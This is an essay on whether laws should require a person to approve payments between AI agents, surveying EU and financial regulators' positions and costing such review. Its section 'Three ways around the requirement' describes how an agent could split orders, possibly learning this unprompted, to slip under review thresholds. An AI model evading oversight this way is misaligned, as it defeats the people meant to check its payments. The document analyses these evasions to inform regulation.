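McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. The first complaint goes a little too far, since the act describes the qualities an overseer needs. But the act doesn't limit how many cases one person may handle or set a minimum time for each. Cigna's doctors had competence, training and authority, and they still signed denials in batches.

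The act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models now apply, and they affect agents indirectly. The companies that make these models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that since August the EU's AI Office has been able to ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers could remove a dangerous model from thousands of agents at once, but they are of little use against a single bad contract between two agents that otherwise work well.

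Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. This criticism is fair if the aim is to control what agents do. But the act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and a factory that overpays for brake parts doesn't threaten these unless the parts are faulty.

### What financial regulators ask for

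British officials doubt that it is possible to keep a person in the loop for every action an AI agent takes. Breeden's speech called this "unlikely to be realistic" and suggested that regulators may need better accountability frameworks instead. It also raised the possibility of market-wide controls, similar to circuit breakers, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank of England is also working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate what makes agents trade as a herd.

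The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that members of an advisory group from industry and academia had already warned in February that keeping a human in the loop could become increasingly strained as firms adopt agents. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

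In November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for what their agents do (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). A bank therefore can't answer a complaint by saying the agent made the decision, but it may decide for itself which of the agent's actions a person should approve.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, issued guidance in October 2026 that called for more intensive human oversight of high-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). This is compatible with Breeden's doubt about requiring approval for every action, since the guidance calls for approval only of selected ones.

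An earlier draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), was more specific. For agents that handle customers' money, it suggested human approval, or two separate authorisations, for transactions above a certain value. It also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. This is almost pure human mediation, since the agent can only request a payment. The draft presented these practices as options and did not require any of them.

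The draft dealt with the risk of human review becoming a formality better than most laws do. It defined meaningful oversight as requiring the ability, authority and *incentive* to intervene, and advised firms to investigate reviewers who always approve what an agent recommends. However, it gave the approval of a health insurance claim as an example of a decision that suits a human in the loop, because accuracy matters more than speed. Cigna's experience shows that an insurer's doctor may contribute little unless somebody checks the incentives too.

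American regulators have asked for less. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, puts agents that act without human validation and approval at the top of its list of risks. But Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that FINRA's observations create no new requirements and that its existing rules are meant to apply to any technology. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA's annual report to mean that FINRA expects some human oversight, adjusted quality-control tests, or both. A broker could perhaps meet that expectation with good tests and no human approver. The market access rule already takes a similar approach to brokers' orders.

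In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins to explain the agency's view of AI agents that trade for retail customers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

UK Finance (2025), the British banking trade association, says that expectations about a human in the loop are unclear and that some people see the idea as fundamentally at odds with agents. Its members would benefit from looser rules, but the complaint is reasonable because a bank that doesn't know which payments need a person may send too many to its reviewers, which makes careful review less likely.

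### Forty-two people for the largest 1%

A law could remove that uncertainty by specifying which transactions need a person's approval. Suppose a payment network handles a million transactions between agents each day, and a person must approve each of the largest 1%, which takes two minutes per transaction.

- 1% of a million is 10,000 reviews a day.
- At two minutes each, they take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours.
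- That is 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

The network would need about 59 people, each working five days a week, to cover all seven days. At the $60 an hour used in earlier examples, the reviews cost $20,000 a day, which is $2 for each transaction reviewed, or 2 cents for each transaction overall. Reviewing every transaction would take more than 4,000 people a day, so reviewing only 1% makes it affordable to require human review.

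The delay is harder to control. Each of three 14-person shifts can review 420 transactions an hour, and an average of 417 arrive, which leaves almost no slack and no time for meal breaks. If half the day's large transactions arrived in four busy hours, the reviewers would fall more than 3,300 behind and need nearly 20 hours to catch up. The network could hire more people for busy periods, and the added cost per transaction would still be small.

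Whether the reviews are worth $20,000 a day depends on what they catch. Suppose one of each day's 10,000 transactions would cause a $100,000 loss. Reviewers would have to catch more than a fifth of these harmful transactions for the reviews to save more than they cost. If they caught 13.6%, the rate for the testers in Anthropic's study of approval fatigue, each one caught would cost about $147,000 in reviews. At 50%, it would cost $40,000.

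Specialists should do better than those testers, but each would handle 240 transactions a day and see a harmful one only about once every two months. They might also pass the work to software. McClune cites a report that OpenAI contractors hired to grade a model's answers lost their jobs for using AI to do it. The network would need to test its reviewers regularly with planted errors.

A transaction's size is also an imperfect guide to its danger. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It ordered live fish and lost over $1,000, partly by giving away a PlayStation. A rule that sent only the largest transactions to a reviewer would have missed the giveaway. A better trigger for review would combine the amount with other warning signs, such as a new supplier or an unusual price, though the firms would then have more room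 to argue about which transactions qualify.

### Three ways around the requirement

#### Splitting the transaction

If the threshold for review is $10,000, an agent can turn a $50,000 order into six orders of about $8,300. A human buyer might find this tedious, but it takes an agent no effort. An agent might also learn to do this without being told to, if its owner rewards it for closing deals quickly.

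A rule that always selects the largest 1% of transactions for human review is harder to escape than a fixed threshold, because some transactions are always the largest. But splitting transactions can still make the reviews much less informative. Suppose there are a million transactions in a day, and the owners of the largest 10,000 split each into ten. The total rises to 1,090,000, so people review 10,900, only slightly more than before. If the pieces are still larger than everything else, the reviewers see only about 11% of them, and each piece looks like an ordinary order.

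The usual remedy is to add related transactions together. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, counting a customer's deposits on the same day as one, and it is a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. A similar law for agents could treat everything two companies trade within a week as one transaction. This would catch simple splitting, but a firm could still spread the order among several suppliers or buy through affiliates. The network would have to identify who really owns each agent, which Stocker and Lehr warn may be hard.

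#### Moving to another country

The agents could also sign their contracts through subsidiaries in a country without the rule. Trading in German bond futures moved out of the London pit in about two years once a cheaper market was available. Agents could move faster, because they have no screens to install or habits to change.

Lawmakers could reduce this by tying the rule to the payer's bank instead of the place where the agents make the contract. If a French company bought through a subsidiary in Singapore but paid from a French account, a person in France could still have to release the money. The EU AI Act can similarly apply to a foreign system if people use its output in the EU.

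This works less well when companies don't pay for each deal separately. Two firms whose agents trade a thousand times a month can add up what each owes the other and settle with one transfer. The person at the bank would then see a single large sum, after the goods had moved, and would have little idea which deal was bad. The subsidiary could also open its own account abroad, although a company that pays wages and taxes in France can't move all its banking out of the country.

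#### Calling two agents one system

A marketplace could avoid a law on transactions "between AI systems" by combining the buyer's and the seller's agents into a single program that takes both sides' wishes and returns a price. No message would pass from one AI system to another, but the buyer and seller would be in the same position as before.

The boundary of an AI system depends partly on how a company describes its software. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for assuming that regulators can draw such boundaries clearly when a system goes into use. A better rule would depend on whether money or a legal duty passes from one owner to another, regardless of the software. The European payment rule works roughly this way, because it is based on who is paying.

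But a rule about owners would miss agents that work for the same company. A factory's planning agent could tell its purchasing agent to order ten times too much steel, and the rule would not apply until the steel company was involved. The rule could also cover too much. A corporate group with 50 subsidiaries might need a person to release routine transfers between them, unless the law treated the group as one owner, which would bring back the problem of affiliates.

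### Should a person have to release the money?

The case for requiring a person to release a payment is strongest when the payment can't be reversed. Liability applies only after the damage is done, when the company responsible may be unable to pay for it. A reviewer at the bank can stop the payment without first proving whose agent was at fault.

Most money passes through a fairly small number of regulated firms, and regulators can inspect a bank far more easily than a million agents. Denton (2025) argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that financial infrastructure could provide pragmatic, scalable and reversible "chokepoints" for monitoring and controlling agents. But software could guard these chokepoints too, so Denton's argument supports controls on payments more clearly than it supports placing a person between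 agents.

Those who prefer accountability rules reply that the firm is better placed to choose the checks. A steel company knows that the wrong grade of steel is a greater danger than a large invoice, while the law can only base checks on the size of the invoice. If the company pays for its agents' mistakes, it can assign people where they catch the most mistakes and use software elsewhere. Accountability rules also don't require a reviewer who can judge every kind of contract. Stocker and Lehr expect agents to negotiate more prices individually, which would leave an outside reviewer with no public price for comparison.

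Supporters of release can answer that firms often don't choose well. Knight Capital lacked a basic check even though it faced almost the full cost of its own failure. Responsibility can also be hard to assign when one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. The victim has to wait for compensation while the three companies argue in court.

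A law can solve much of that problem by naming the responsible party in advance, as European law does when it makes a bank pay for unauthorised payments it didn't authenticate. It could also require insurance and records of what each agent agreed to. This approach is the better general answer because it still works when systems are merged or agents get faster. It also works when an agent splits an order, because the same firm owes the money for every piece.

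Accountability is least convincing as a safeguard against the rare loss that nobody could repay. A person should have to release any payment that could cause such a loss, preferably someone at the payer's bank with the authority to call the company and check. This only works for payments that can wait. Even an automatic delay of an hour would give the company time to notice an error and cancel, but most companies won't look at a pending payment unless that is someone's job.
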